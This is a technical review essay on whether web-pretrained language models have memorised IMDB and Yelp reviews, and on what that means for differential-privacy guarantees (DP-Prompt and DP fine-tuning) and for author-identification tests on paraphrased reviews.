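Bordt and colleagues measured how long a model benefits from seeing questions in training. They inserted questions during a short period of a 124-million-parameter model's training and then continued on fresh text. After five times the "Chinchilla" amount of further data, where one Chinchilla is a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model stopped forgetting before the benefit had disappeared.

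Bordt and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B. Four copies of each test question raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, and 87% of this gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. The effect of copied web reviews would probably fade less, because developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the copies throughout training. Both Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found that spread-out copies had the strongest lasting effect.

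Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the model has lost all trace of a text. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), models saw five copies of a test set early in a stretch of pretraining. Their scores jumped, then returned to the level of the clean models. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason, could then widen the gap again, to 4% in the smallest model, so some trace of the test had presumably survived. Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to privacy, because models may forget random strings or identifying details differently from benchmark questions.

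Instruction tuning on IMDB or Yelp is worse than including a few copies early in a web crawl, because it includes the labels and much less text follows to dilute the reviews. Late exposure doesn't guarantee complete memorisation, though. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers deliberately included benchmark test sets in its last 100 billion tokens of training, but the model still answered some of the questions incorrectly.

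### Applying the results to commercial models

The largest Hubble corpus has 500 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. If memorisation depended only on a text's share of the corpus, 16 copies in Hubble would correspond to 480 in Llama 3. But larger models memorise from fewer copies, so the conversion also depends on model size.

Bordt and colleagues offer a rough way to account for both. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, and it needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same amount. This suggests comparing models by tokens per parameter. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model had about 60 tokens per parameter on the larger corpus. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would have had nearly 1,900, and should retain much less from the same number of copies. The 405-billion-parameter version had only about 37, so it might retain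 more than Hubble did. But two OLMo models are weak evidence for applying this rule to a model with 405 billion parameters.

Bordt and colleagues also estimated forgetting in the 405-billion-parameter model directly from its training settings. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The direct contribution of an update made at step s is multiplied, by step t, by

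w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) · (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) · … · (1 − γₜλ),

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. In their small models, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. Applied to Llama 3 405B, with an assumed λ of 0.1, it suggests that the model has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This is an extrapolation, since an early update can also influence the model indirectly by changing how it learns from later text. And even if the estimate is right, it gives no such assurance about a review that appeared in the other 90%.

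Dilution may also be weaker in practice than in these experiments, where the number of copies stayed fixed as the corpus grew. A developer who collects ten times as many web pages and code repositories will probably collect more copies of the IMDB dataset too. Unless deduplication removes the extra copies, each review's share of the corpus could stay about the same while the model gets larger.

The general patterns probably hold for commercial models, but the thresholds don't carry over as easily. A researcher who learned that a commercial model's training corpus contained 20 copies of a review couldn't tell from Hubble's results whether the model had memorised it. They would have to test that model.

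## What the privacy proofs assume about pretraining

A proof of differential privacy covers every review and every possible attack, so it could settle questions that experiments on other models leave open. But two of the guarantees that researchers have tested on IMDB and Yelp reviews, one for DP-Prompt (Utpala and colleagues' paraphrasing method) and one for DP fine-tuning, come with a condition about pretraining that web-trained models may not meet. Neither proof uses its condition, so both guarantees hold even if the model saw the reviews during pretraining. However, they offer less protection than a reviewer would probably expect.

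### The DP-Prompt theorem

At each step of the paraphrase, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If uⱼ is the logit of token j and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing token k is

pₖ = exp(uₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T).

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it has n tokens.

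Utpala and colleagues suppose that the model has not been pretrained on the distribution the private documents come from, and that every logit lies between b₁ and b₂. Their theorem then states that the n tokens satisfy local DP with

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

Their appendix drops the factor of 2 when it restates the theorem, but the proof that follows ends with it.

The proof starts with one token. Take any two reviews, D and D′, and let u and u′ be the logits the model produces for them. The two probabilities of choosing token k have the ratio

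pₖ/p′ₖ = exp((uₖ − u′ₖ)/T) · [Σⱼ exp(u′ⱼ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)].

The factor before the brackets compares the two logits of the chosen token, which both lie between b₁ and b₂, so it is at most exp((b₂ − b₁)/T). The factor in brackets is a ratio of two sums over the vocabulary. Each term in the numerator is at most exp((b₂ − b₁)/T) times the matching term in the denominator, so the same bound applies to the ratio. Multiplying the two bounds gives exp(2(b₂ − b₁)/T), so ε for one token is 2(b₂ − b₁)/T.

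The model chooses each token based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The proof compares the probability of the same paraphrase under D and D′, so the tokens so far are identical and only the review differs. The one-token limit therefore applies at every step. Multiplying the n ratios adds their ε values, a rule known as composition, which proves the theorem.

This argument requires that the limits on the logits not depend on the private review and that the program sample from the whole vocabulary. Many programs choose only among the 40 highest-scoring tokens by default, so a token could be possible for D but impossible for D′, which no finite ε allows.

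The proof does not depend on the condition on pretraining. Both limits would be the same even if the logits came from a model that had trained on D a thousand times. The proof also holds unchanged if different models process the two reviews, one trained on D and the other on D′, as long as both models' logits stay between the same b₁ and b₂.

### What the model can reveal by itself

The condition may be there to rule out a different leak, through the model's parameters. Suppose an attacker has both the paraphrase and the model, and wants to know whether the original was D or D′. By Bayes' rule, the odds of D against D′ become

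odds after = odds before × Pr[model | D]/Pr[model | D′] × Pr[paraphrase | D, model]/Pr[paraphrase | D′, model].

The theorem limits the last ratio to e^ε. The model's ratio equals 1 if the review had no effect on the model's training, but the theorem sets no limit on that ratio if the model trained on the review.

As an extreme case, imagine a paraphraser that outputs "A customer reviewed a business" for every review. Its ε is zero because its output never changes. But if the paraphraser's underlying model can complete a review word for word from its first sentence, that review is not private.

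This is consistent with how DP normally works. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to private synthetic data, explains that the guarantee holds even against an attacker who can link the release with outside datasets. The guarantee limits what the release adds to the attacker's knowledge, and a model that has memorised the review is one more outside source.

The condition is also stricter than it needs to be, because it excludes any model trained on the distribution of the private documents. A model trained only on other people's Yelp reviews would fail it, even though the private review was not in its training data. A model trained on no reviews at all would probably paraphrase them badly. Requiring that the document and any close copies be absent from the training data would be enough to rule out this leak.

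Local DP is also supposed to protect people from whoever collects their data. If a review is in a pretraining corpus, the model's developer already has it. Anyone who uses DP-Prompt with ChatGPT also has to send the original to OpenAI, which Utpala and colleagues admit "defeats the fundamental motivation" of local DP. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini similarly argue in their *Position* paper that pretraining works best with models too large for people's own devices, so users may have to give private data to a third party to benefit from a model with a DP guarantee.

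### A limit of 4,000

The bound on the paraphrase survives exposure, but it is too loose to be of practical use. Suppose the logits span a range of 20, the temperature is 1.5 and the paraphrase has 150 tokens. The range is only an illustration, but Utpala and colleagues used that temperature in some of their tests and that maximum length with open models. The theorem gives

ε = 2 × 150 × 20 / 1.5 = 4,000.

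The same paraphrase could then be e^4000, or about 10^1737, times more likely for one review than for another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are only about 10^705 possible paraphrases of that length. The bound would therefore allow a program to print the original review almost every time it was the input, and almost never otherwise. Ponomareva and colleagues call an ε below ten reasonable and one below one strong, but in this example even a single token has an ε of about 27.

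A better proof wouldn't help much unless it used more information about the model than its logit range. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a logit range of 20, the most extreme logits possible give an ε of about 24 per token, or 3,600 for the whole paraphrase. Any valid bound based only on the range must be at least that large.

Raising the temperature lowers ε but garbles the text. Reducing ε to 1 in this example would require a temperature of 6,000. The most likely token would then be at most 0.3% more likely than the least likely one, so the output would be a string of random tokens. ChatGPT's paraphrases were already partly garbled at a temperature of 2.

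In their main experiments, Utpala and colleagues did not limit the logits to a fixed range, because ChatGPT doesn't reveal them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because computers can only store numbers up to a certain size. But they ran the open models in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. If the logits could range from −65,504 to 65,504, the same formula would give an ε of about 26 million.

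The paraphrases may still be safe when the bound is useless, because the theorem doesn't show how well the randomness hides the author. Utpala and colleagues therefore compare methods by how well attackers identify the authors, rather than by ε. The theorem also doesn't establish whether exposure to the reviews during pretraining helps an attacker, which is the practical question for DP-Prompt.

### The disjointness condition for DP fine-tuning

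Central DP can give much tighter guarantees. Kurakin and colleagues fine-tuned their model at ε = 1, 3 and 10 for a whole review, so it matters a great deal whether those guarantees hold.

DP fine-tuning computes a gradient for each review, the direction in which to move the parameters to predict that review better. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, sums the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model with the result. One review can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

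The proof holds whatever the model learned in pretraining. If the model had memorised a review, that review's gradient would probably be short, since there would be little left to learn. A new review might have a gradient longer than C, which the program would shorten to C. The proof depends only on this limit, just as the proof for DP-Prompt depends only on the limits on the logits.

The calculation of ε depends on other assumptions, such as how the program selects reviews for each update. Kurakin and colleagues disclose that their calculation assumes independent random draws, but they shuffled the data instead. This leaves a gap in the formal guarantee whether or not the model has seen the reviews before.

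Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless limit the guarantee to cases where the pretraining and private datasets have no records in common. They write that the process that produces the model is then differentially private with respect to the private dataset, but that this is "no longer the case" if the datasets overlap. They conclude that the overlap with GPT-2's training data invalidates the guarantees in earlier work.

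*Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems* (2023) describes fine-tuning Google's T5 models under DP to write artificial search queries, and similarly warns that the guarantees would be "undermined" if the models had already seen the real ones. The researchers took random samples of 10,000 query-text pairs, looked for exact matches in T5's pretraining corpus, and judged the overlap acceptable. But a low overlap doesn't protect a person whose query was in the corpus.

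Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) interpret the guarantee differently in *SYNBENCH*, a benchmark for private text generation. It still limits the effect of including a record in the private dataset, they write, but it is "conditional on the pre-trained generator" and doesn't account for what the model saw in pretraining.

Theoretical work on learning from public and private data supports this interpretation. *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data* (2019) requires an algorithm to satisfy DP with respect to the private sample, whatever the public sample contains. This definition would allow a public sample that repeated every private record. In *Private Distribution Learning with Public Data* (2023), Ben-David, Bie and colleagues also apply the privacy requirement only to the private samples.

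This definition can have odd consequences. *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (2023) describes an estimator that averages the public samples and ignores the private ones. This estimator satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0. By the same reasoning, a program could publish the entire public dataset at ε = 0, even if every private record was also in it. The guarantee would be mathematically correct because the program never read the private copies, but it would do little to protect the people who wrote them.

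### Two ways to remove a review

The disagreement is about which datasets count as neighbours. DP compares the results with and without a record. When a review is in both the pretraining data and the private dataset, "without it" can mean removing it from the private dataset only or from both.

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) sets this out as a game. A challenger randomly decides whether to add a text to the pretraining data and, separately, whether to add it to the fine-tuning data. An attacker then tries to work out the challenger's choices from the resulting models. A review can be in both datasets, only the pretraining data, only the fine-tuning data, or neither, and the guarantee covers only some comparisons between these four cases. The table assumes ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning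 with ε = 1 and δ = 0.

| Where the review is | Compared with | Largest change in the probability of any output |
|---|---|---|
| Private dataset only | Neither dataset | Factor of 2.7 |
| Both datasets | Pretraining corpus only | Factor of 2.7 |
| Pretraining corpus only | Neither dataset | No guaranteed limit |
| Both datasets | Neither dataset | No guaranteed limit |

Sun and colleagues describe comparisons in which only the private dataset changes. Kurakin and colleagues don't say which neighbouring datasets they mean when the pretraining and private data overlap, but their conclusion makes sense if a review is removed from both. The two interpretations differ only for reviews that appear in both datasets, because removing any other review from the private dataset removes it from all the training data.

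"Invalidates" is therefore too strong if it refers to the DP inequality. Kurakin and colleagues define their guarantee for a single training run and the addition or removal of one example, and overlap doesn't violate that guarantee. But they are right that we can't conclude from the fine-tuning ε that an overlapping review is safe in the finished model.

Ponomareva and colleagues advise researchers to report, along with ε, the privacy unit (such as a single review or everything by one user) and whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. This second choice matters because a guarantee for replacement is about twice as strong at the same ε. For models pretrained on web text, researchers should also report whether the record changes in the pretraining corpus or only in the private dataset.

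A review could be exposed even if the two datasets have no record in common. The pretraining corpus might contain a copy with one word changed, and the model could have memorised nearly all of the review from that copy. Kurakin and colleagues search for shared runs of 50 tokens, which is stricter than their stated condition because it would also find such a copy of a long review.

The distinction also matters for interpreting privacy audits. Sun and colleagues ran membership attacks on synthetic text, and at some thresholds the attacks did better than the stated ε should allow. They suggest that pretraining exposure might explain this. But they randomly varied only whether a target text was in the private dataset, and the model's pretraining was the same either way. The guarantee covers that comparison, with or without exposure. Exposure might bring an attack closer to the theoretical limit,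 but it can't push the attack past that limit if the DP method works correctly. Chance or an implementation error is a more likely explanation. Sun and colleagues note that the results at several of these thresholds rest on few errors and are sensitive to sampling.

### When cleaning the corpus reveals something

Kurakin and colleagues met their condition by cleaning The Pile, but the private data determined what they deleted, which creates a formal problem.

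If a review in The Pile is also in the private dataset, the cleaning removes it, and the model trains on it only during fine-tuning, with noise. Otherwise, the review stays in The Pile, and the model trains on it without protection. Someone with the original version of The Pile could look for a review in it that the model shows no sign of having learned, and infer that the review was in the private dataset. The whole procedure, including the cleaning, therefore has no guaranteed finite ε for such reviews. Kurakin and colleagues' stated guarantee is unaffected because it covers only the training run.

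The practical risk is probably small. Detecting that a single copy of a review is missing from a model's training data is about as hard as detecting that it is present. A successful attacker would learn only that the review was in the private dataset, since its text was already public. That hardly matters for film reviews, but it could if the private dataset came from a clinic and a patient had posted the same account of an illness online.

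A developer could avoid the problem with a rule that doesn't depend on the private data, such as excluding every page from IMDB and Yelp. But this would leave copies on other sites, so it might protect the text of the reviews less well.

### If pretraining were private too

If pretraining also satisfied differential privacy (DP), composition would limit the total privacy loss for a review in both datasets. For example, if pretraining had an ε of 2 and fine-tuning had an ε of 1, with δ zero in both and one copy of the review in each dataset, the combined ε would be at most 3.

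The calculation goes from "neither dataset" to "both datasets" in two steps. Adding the review to the pretraining corpus changes the probability of getting any particular pretrained model by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Fine-tuning on an unchanged private dataset can't increase this factor, because DP still holds after any further processing that doesn't use the protected record again. Adding the review to the private dataset as well changes the probabilities by a further factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The total is at most

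e² × e¹ = e³ ≈ 20,

so the review has a combined ε of 3. An outsider who thought there was a 10% chance that the review was in both datasets rather than neither could raise that estimate to at most 69% after seeing the model. With an ε of 1, the maximum would be 23%.

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes composition as a way to track the overall privacy budget when several DP methods use the same data. Kurakin and colleagues suggest training a classifier first on private synthetic reviews and then, with DP, on the real ones, and they note that the two steps would have to share a privacy budget. Pretraining on copies of the reviews also uses the real data, but it has no budget.

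A few developers have pretrained models with DP, but *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) describes the usual procedure as pretraining without privacy protection and then fine-tuning with it. This procedure gives no pretraining ε to add to the total. Reporting only the fine-tuning ε in effect counts pretraining as zero, which is correct for a review that had no influence on the pretraining corpus, but not for one that was in it.

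Private pretraining would also protect some reviews much better than others. If its guarantee treats each document as a separate record, a review with 20 copies in the corpus has an ε of 20 × 2 = 40 for pretraining, and 41 after fine-tuning. The permitted factor rises from about 20 for a single copy to about 6 × 10^17. A Yelp review that nobody had copied would keep a meaningful guarantee, while an IMDB review stored in 20 code repositories would have almost none, unless the developer removed the duplicates or counted all the copies as one record. The guarantee also weakens if the records are fixed-length blocks and a review runs across two of them, because the review then counts twice and its combined ε is 5 instead of 3.

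## Author-identification tests on rewritten reviews

The DP-Prompt theorem allows almost any leak at the settings tested, so the case for the method depends on how poorly attackers identify authors from its output. Utpala and colleagues measured this on 15,000 IMDB reviews and 17,336 Yelp reviews. Each set comes from ten authors, and every review is labelled positive or negative.

### The DP-Prompt experiment

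In the main test, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) paraphrased each review at a temperature of 1.5. One classifier then labelled each paraphrase as positive or negative, and another simulated an attacker by predicting which of the ten authors wrote the original.

The "static" attacker was trained on original reviews and tested on paraphrases. The "adaptive" attacker was trained on paraphrases labelled with the right author. Someone with ten suspects could build such a training set by collecting their public reviews and paraphrasing them with the same model. Each attacker came in two versions. One was BERT, fine-tuned on the text, and the other was a small network that took as input only an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text's meaning.

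The scores are F1 scores, which combine how often the attacker is right when it names an author with the share of that author's reviews it finds. A perfect attacker scores 1, and random guessing among ten authors scores about 0.1.

Paraphrasing left the sentiment score unchanged and lowered all the author-identification scores. The paper shows the lowered scores only in charts, and its text is unclear about whether the drops are percentages of the original score or percentage points. The table gives results for both interpretations.

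| Attacker | Reviews | F1 on originals | Reported fall | New F1 if a percentage | New F1 if points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, static | IMDB | 0.93 | 46% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Embedding, adaptive | IMDB | 0.93 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Embedding, static | Yelp | 0.86 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Embedding, adaptive | Yelp | 0.86 | 29% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| BERT, static | IMDB | 0.99 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
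| BERT, adaptive | IMDB | 0.99 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| BERT, static | Yelp | 0.97 | 73% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERT, adaptive | Yelp | 0.97 | 24% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The abstract gives falls of 46% and 26% in identification scores on IMDB, both for embedding attackers (the body of the paper has 25% for the second). The wording suggests relative percentages rather than percentage points, but the original scores are so close to 1 that the two are nearly the same. The choice of attacker matters much more. With BERT trained on paraphrases, the score fell by only 10%, and the attacker still identified most of the reviewers. A good paraphrase keeps the subject of a review, so someone who mostly reviews horror films may be easy to pick out from ten people however the sentences are worded.

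### Does the defence hold up?

Utpala and colleagues' first reason for not worrying about exposure is that nobody has published paraphrases of these reviews. This is probably true, and if so, a model couldn't have memorised answers to the paraphrasing task. But the sentiment score depends only on whether the paraphrase keeps the review's positive or negative sentiment, which a model could have learned from the review's label.

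At a low temperature, a remembered label should make little difference, because the whole review is in the prompt and a good model can tell whether the writer liked the film. It could matter more at a high temperature. Suppose the model chooses between "loved" and "hated", and gives the right word a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 1. At 1.5, this falls to 0.81. If remembering the label raised the probability at 1 to 0.99, the probability at 1.5 would be about 0.96, and the model would pick the wrong word about a quarter as often at that temperature. Nobody has measured whether this happens with real reviews.

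The first argument is weakest for Flan-T5, whose developers trained it both to label IMDB and Yelp reviews and to write them. Utpala and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter version. In the embedding attackers' static set-up, its IMDB paraphrases had a sentiment F1 of 0.75 at a temperature of 0.75, and 0.46 at 1.5. ChatGPT's paraphrases matched the originals on sentiment at 1.5, so training on the labels clearly wasn't enough to preserve sentiment. Flan-T5 did better than StableLM-Tuned, a 7-billion-parameter model whose paraphrases scored 0.68 at the lower temperature and also revealed more about who wrote the reviews. Exposure to the labels might explain some of that advantage, but so might Flan-T5's different architecture. It is also unclear how many of the author-labelled reviews were in its training data.

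The paper's second argument is that a model that just copied reviews would fail the author test. That is true of a model that copied most of them, but if ChatGPT had copied 1% of the IMDB reviews word for word, static BERT's score would have risen by only about 0.005, too little to notice. A better check would be to count the long runs of words that each paraphrase shares with its original. The author test also can't detect a memorised label, because knowing that a review is positive gives almost no information about which of ten people wrote it.

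The third argument is that older methods have the same problem because they use embeddings trained on Common Crawl. This would be a reason not to single out DP-Prompt, but it wouldn't make anyone's results more reliable. It also seems partly wrong, since the word embeddings in the experiments are called "glove-wiki-gigaword-50", after Wikipedia and Gigaword, a collection of newswire text. Even if the training data had included reviews, these embeddings couldn't reproduce one as a large language model might, because they store only 50 numbers for each word in the vocabulary.

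### Matching a paraphrase to the public original

The ten-way test doesn't measure the risk that an attacker finds the original review on Yelp and identifies its author from the username next to it, without having to recognise the author's style.

An example in the DP-Prompt paper suggests that finding the original review might be easy. A Yelp reviewer describes an $8 happy-hour cocktail, a club soda for $3.25, and seared tuna with portabello "fries". ChatGPT's paraphrase at a temperature of 1.5 rewrites every sentence but keeps all these details. Few other reviews are likely to mention both the $3.25 price and the portabello "fries".

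Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, tested this kind of matching on court cases and Wikipedia biographies. They first removed names and other identifying details, then had a 4-billion-parameter model reword the documents. About 60% of the phrases that occurred in only one original remained in the reworded court cases, and 49% in the biographies. Lison and Anderson could remove nearly all of these by telling the model which phrases to change. But when they compared embeddings of the rewritten texts with those of every document in the collection, the original was still the closest match in the vast majority of cases. In a separate test on the court cases, they had to black out about half the words to prevent such matches.

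The success rate might be lower for reviews, which are shorter than court cases and contain fewer details. Lison and Anderson consider embedding attacks a less pressing concern because the attacker needs the full original texts, but anyone can get those for IMDB and Yelp.

Testing on public reviews can make a rewriting method look worse than it would on private records, because an attacker can search public reviews for the original but a stranger can't search a hospital's files. This search would work just as well if the rewriting model had never seen the reviews. The model's memory would matter if an attacker had no copy of the originals and asked a model to supply one.

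### Later tests on the same ten Yelp users

Much of the follow-up work uses the same ten Yelp reviewers. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024), which adds a second round of rewriting, and *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025), which gives some words more of the privacy budget than others, both use 17,295 reviews by these users. Both papers also test whether an attacker can infer a reviewer's gender from Trustpilot reviews.

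Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, compared three kinds of rewriting on this set. They ran DP-Prompt with Flan-T5. DP-BART adds noise to a model's internal representation of the review. Their own method, PrivFill, removes one sentence at a time and has a model write a replacement that fits the rest. These are the author F1 scores, with a fine-tuned model as the attacker:

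| Rewriting method | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DP-Prompt, temperature 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DP-Prompt, temperature 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| DP-BART, ε = 500 per review | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1,000 per review | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| PrivFill with BART, no DP | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| PrivFill with Flan-T5, no DP | 0.50 | 0.67 |

DP-Prompt reduced both attackers' accuracy to roughly what they would get by always naming the most prolific author (17.6%), but the text it produced was often hard to read. Most of the other methods look far safer against the static attacker than against the adaptive one.

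The gap is even wider in an earlier paper, *DP-MLM* (2024). Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues took 250 reviews from each of the ten users and replaced words one at a time, with ε = 10 per token. The static attacker scored 0.14 and the adaptive one 0.62. The rewriting program left unchanged common words such as "the" and "but", which people use at characteristic rates, so an attacker that had learned to ignore the odd replacements could probably still recognise an author.

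These papers can't show whether exposure helps a model preserve sentiment, because the Yelp set has 16,043 positive reviews and only 1,252 negative ones. In the test portion that Meisenbacher and colleagues used in 2025, a classifier that labelled every review positive would be right 93.5% of the time. Training on the original reviews gave a score of 95.0%, only 1.5 points higher, and training on the rewritten ones gave between 93.5% and 94.4%.

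Neither paper compares these results with results on reviews the models could not have seen. The papers also replace ChatGPT with Flan-T5, which had been trained on Yelp reviews.

PrivFill would be especially vulnerable to memorisation. Its prompt contains the whole review except for one sentence, and a model that had memorised the review might put the missing sentence back. The models behind PrivFill were also trained further to restore missing sentences, with half of that training on a million web pages from C4. If any of the ten users' reviews were among those pages, the model would have been trained to restore a sentence from the original. This is unlikely for any one review because the sample is such a small part of C4, but comparing the new sentences with the ones they replaced would be an easy check.

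Results on other kinds of text suggest that the rewriting model's training affects what an attacker can find. Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, tested GPT-2 fine-tuned to paraphrase. Even with very little privacy noise, its output didn't return to the style of the original web pages, which Arnold attributes to the narrow range of styles in its paraphrasing data. Differentially private rewriting also made text more impersonal, with fewer personal pronouns and direct questions. A model trained on many reviews might keep more of a reviewer's opinionated tone, which could help preserve sentiment even if the model had never seen the review it was rewriting.

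Plain paraphrasing only partly hides who wrote a text. In *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2024), a smaller Flan-T5 model paraphrased posts by ten bloggers. When the model chose each word from its three most likely candidates, without differential privacy, a static attacker's F1 fell only from 0.66 to 0.53. *I Am No One* (2026) reports a fall to 0.26 for the same ten bloggers with a method that profiles each author's style and then rewrites the text to avoid it.

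### Naming an author without a list of suspects

Attackers can now identify authors without a classifier trained on ten suspects. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public.

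The models can't have memorised those reviews, so they must have recognised the authors from other writing. Desai and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Reddit comments posted after its release. It named the right username for 17% of them, but only when the user had posted in the same forum before. Fable 5.2 got 31% right. Having an AI paraphrase the text was only a partial defence, because clues in the content remained.

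Desai and colleagues didn't test IMDB or Yelp, but their results suggest that the debate about DP-Prompt has been too narrow, because removing a review from the training data wouldn't prevent a model from recognising its author if hundreds of the author's other reviews remained. The most prolific reviewers may be the easiest to recognise, and privacy researchers like to use them because classifiers need many examples. An attacker with web access could do better still. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes matching users across sites by combining models with web searches and pools of candidates.

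### The missing comparison

Researchers could test Utpala and colleagues' defence directly by repeating the experiment on reviews written after the model's training ended. They would take reviews by the same people from before and after that date, match them for length, rating and type of film or business, and have the model paraphrase both groups at the same temperature. If paraphrases of the earlier reviews preserved sentiment better, the model's exposure to reviews during training might have inflated the published result.

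The test should use reviews written after the model's release rather than after its stated training cutoff. Desai and colleagues note that a cutoff generally applies only to pretraining, and developers may use newer text in later stages. The researcher should also screen out newer reviews written by an AI, because the attacker would otherwise be looking for a person's style in text that person didn't write.

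Newer reviews might be harder or easier to paraphrase for reasons unrelated to exposure. A second model could help separate these effects. Suppose the earlier reviews date from 2025 and the later from 2027. A model released in 2024 would not have been trained on either group, while one released at the end of 2026 might have been trained on the first. A difference that appeared only with the newer model would suggest exposure.

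Half the authors should be new to the site and have written little elsewhere. A model may identify established reviewers even from new reviews, as happened with the Reddit users, but it would have much less data on newcomers. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the risk comes from training on an author's other writing rather than on the review itself.

The test would need about 1,600 reviews from each period to detect a difference of five percentage points in a success rate near 50%, and more if many come from the same person. It would also need enough negative reviews for the sentiment score to be meaningful.

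For each paraphrase, the researcher should record separately whether an attacker can name the author, find the original review in a public collection, or get it from the model without such a collection. Only the last requires the model to have retained the review itself.

Even a well-designed author-identification test on rewritten reviews would use fairly harmless text. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated 20,000 texts from each of ten sources on a five-point sensitivity scale. It rated only 2.6% of the Yelp reviews as at least "somewhat private", compared with 77.4% of posts from a mental-health blog. A paraphraser that hides who wrote a complaint about an oil change may still have to keep details that identify a patient when it rewrites a post about their health.

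## Evaluations built to keep private data out of pretraining

Testing a rewriting method on newer reviews would address exposure only in that experiment. In their *Position* paper, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini raise two broader objections to private learning on top of public pretraining, and solving one would not solve the other. They object to calling a web-trained model private, because web text can be sensitive. They also argue that benchmarks taken from the web exaggerate how much public pretraining helps with data that is actually private.

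### The phone number in GPT-2

Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' private messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A user called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model fills in his phone number, fax number, postal address and email address. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the messages, and that Peter published his details himself several years earlier, in a report to the government. Peter is a real person, and GPT-2 does reproduce his phone number.

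Other text gets onto the web without its writers' knowledge. GPT-2 also trained on a transcript of several thousand chat messages about politics, whose writers probably didn't know that anyone was recording them.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that a model can add to the harm done by whoever published the information, because it can spread it much further. They compare this to doxing, where someone collects a person's scattered details and posts them in one place. They relate their argument to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which argues that whether a text is private depends on the context in which people shared it. Peter gave his number to readers of a report, who are a different audience from a chatbot's users.

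They also consider whether the public just needs a better explanation of differential privacy. They doubt this would be enough, because people already find the guarantee hard to understand when there is only one dataset, and here they would have to understand that it protects only some of their data.

The argument is weaker for Yelp reviews, which people write for strangers to read. It still has some force when someone later deletes a review, since deleting it from Yelp doesn't remove it from a trained model.

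### Do web benchmarks overstate the benefit?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini illustrate their complaint about benchmarks mostly with images. CIFAR-10 is a standard test with ten classes of everyday things, such as cats and aeroplanes. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without any training on that dataset, which formally counts as perfect privacy (ε = 0). They argue that this score doesn't show how well CLIP would do on data that isn't on the web, because CIFAR-10 is a sample of web images. BASIC-L, another web-trained model, got only 59.6% on a set of medical images where guessing would get about half right.

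They call the two possibilities Transfermania, where public data represents sensitive tasks well, and Privacyland, where it doesn't. In a later version of the paper, they cite evidence against their worry. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on large public image collections, fine-tuned them with DP on chest X-rays and other images, and came reasonably close to the best non-private results. But that study did not train a model privately from scratch, so it is unclear how much the public pretraining contributed. Results on X-rays may also not carry over to text.

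They propose testing instead on sensitive data that has been released for research, such as medical records or emails. This also takes some care, because the best-known public collection of emails, from the company Enron, is part of The Pile, a pretraining dataset.

### Hospital notes behind an access agreement

*InvisibleInk* uses notes from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records. Researchers must apply for access and agree not to share the records, so a web crawler shouldn't find them.

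The method writes synthetic text one token at a time. At each step it runs the language model once for each of B private notes, with that note in the prompt, and once with no note. If φᵢ(y) is the logit of token y with note i in the prompt and φ₀(y) is the logit with no note, the method samples from

φ₀(y) + (1/B) · Σ clip(φᵢ(y) − φ₀(y)),

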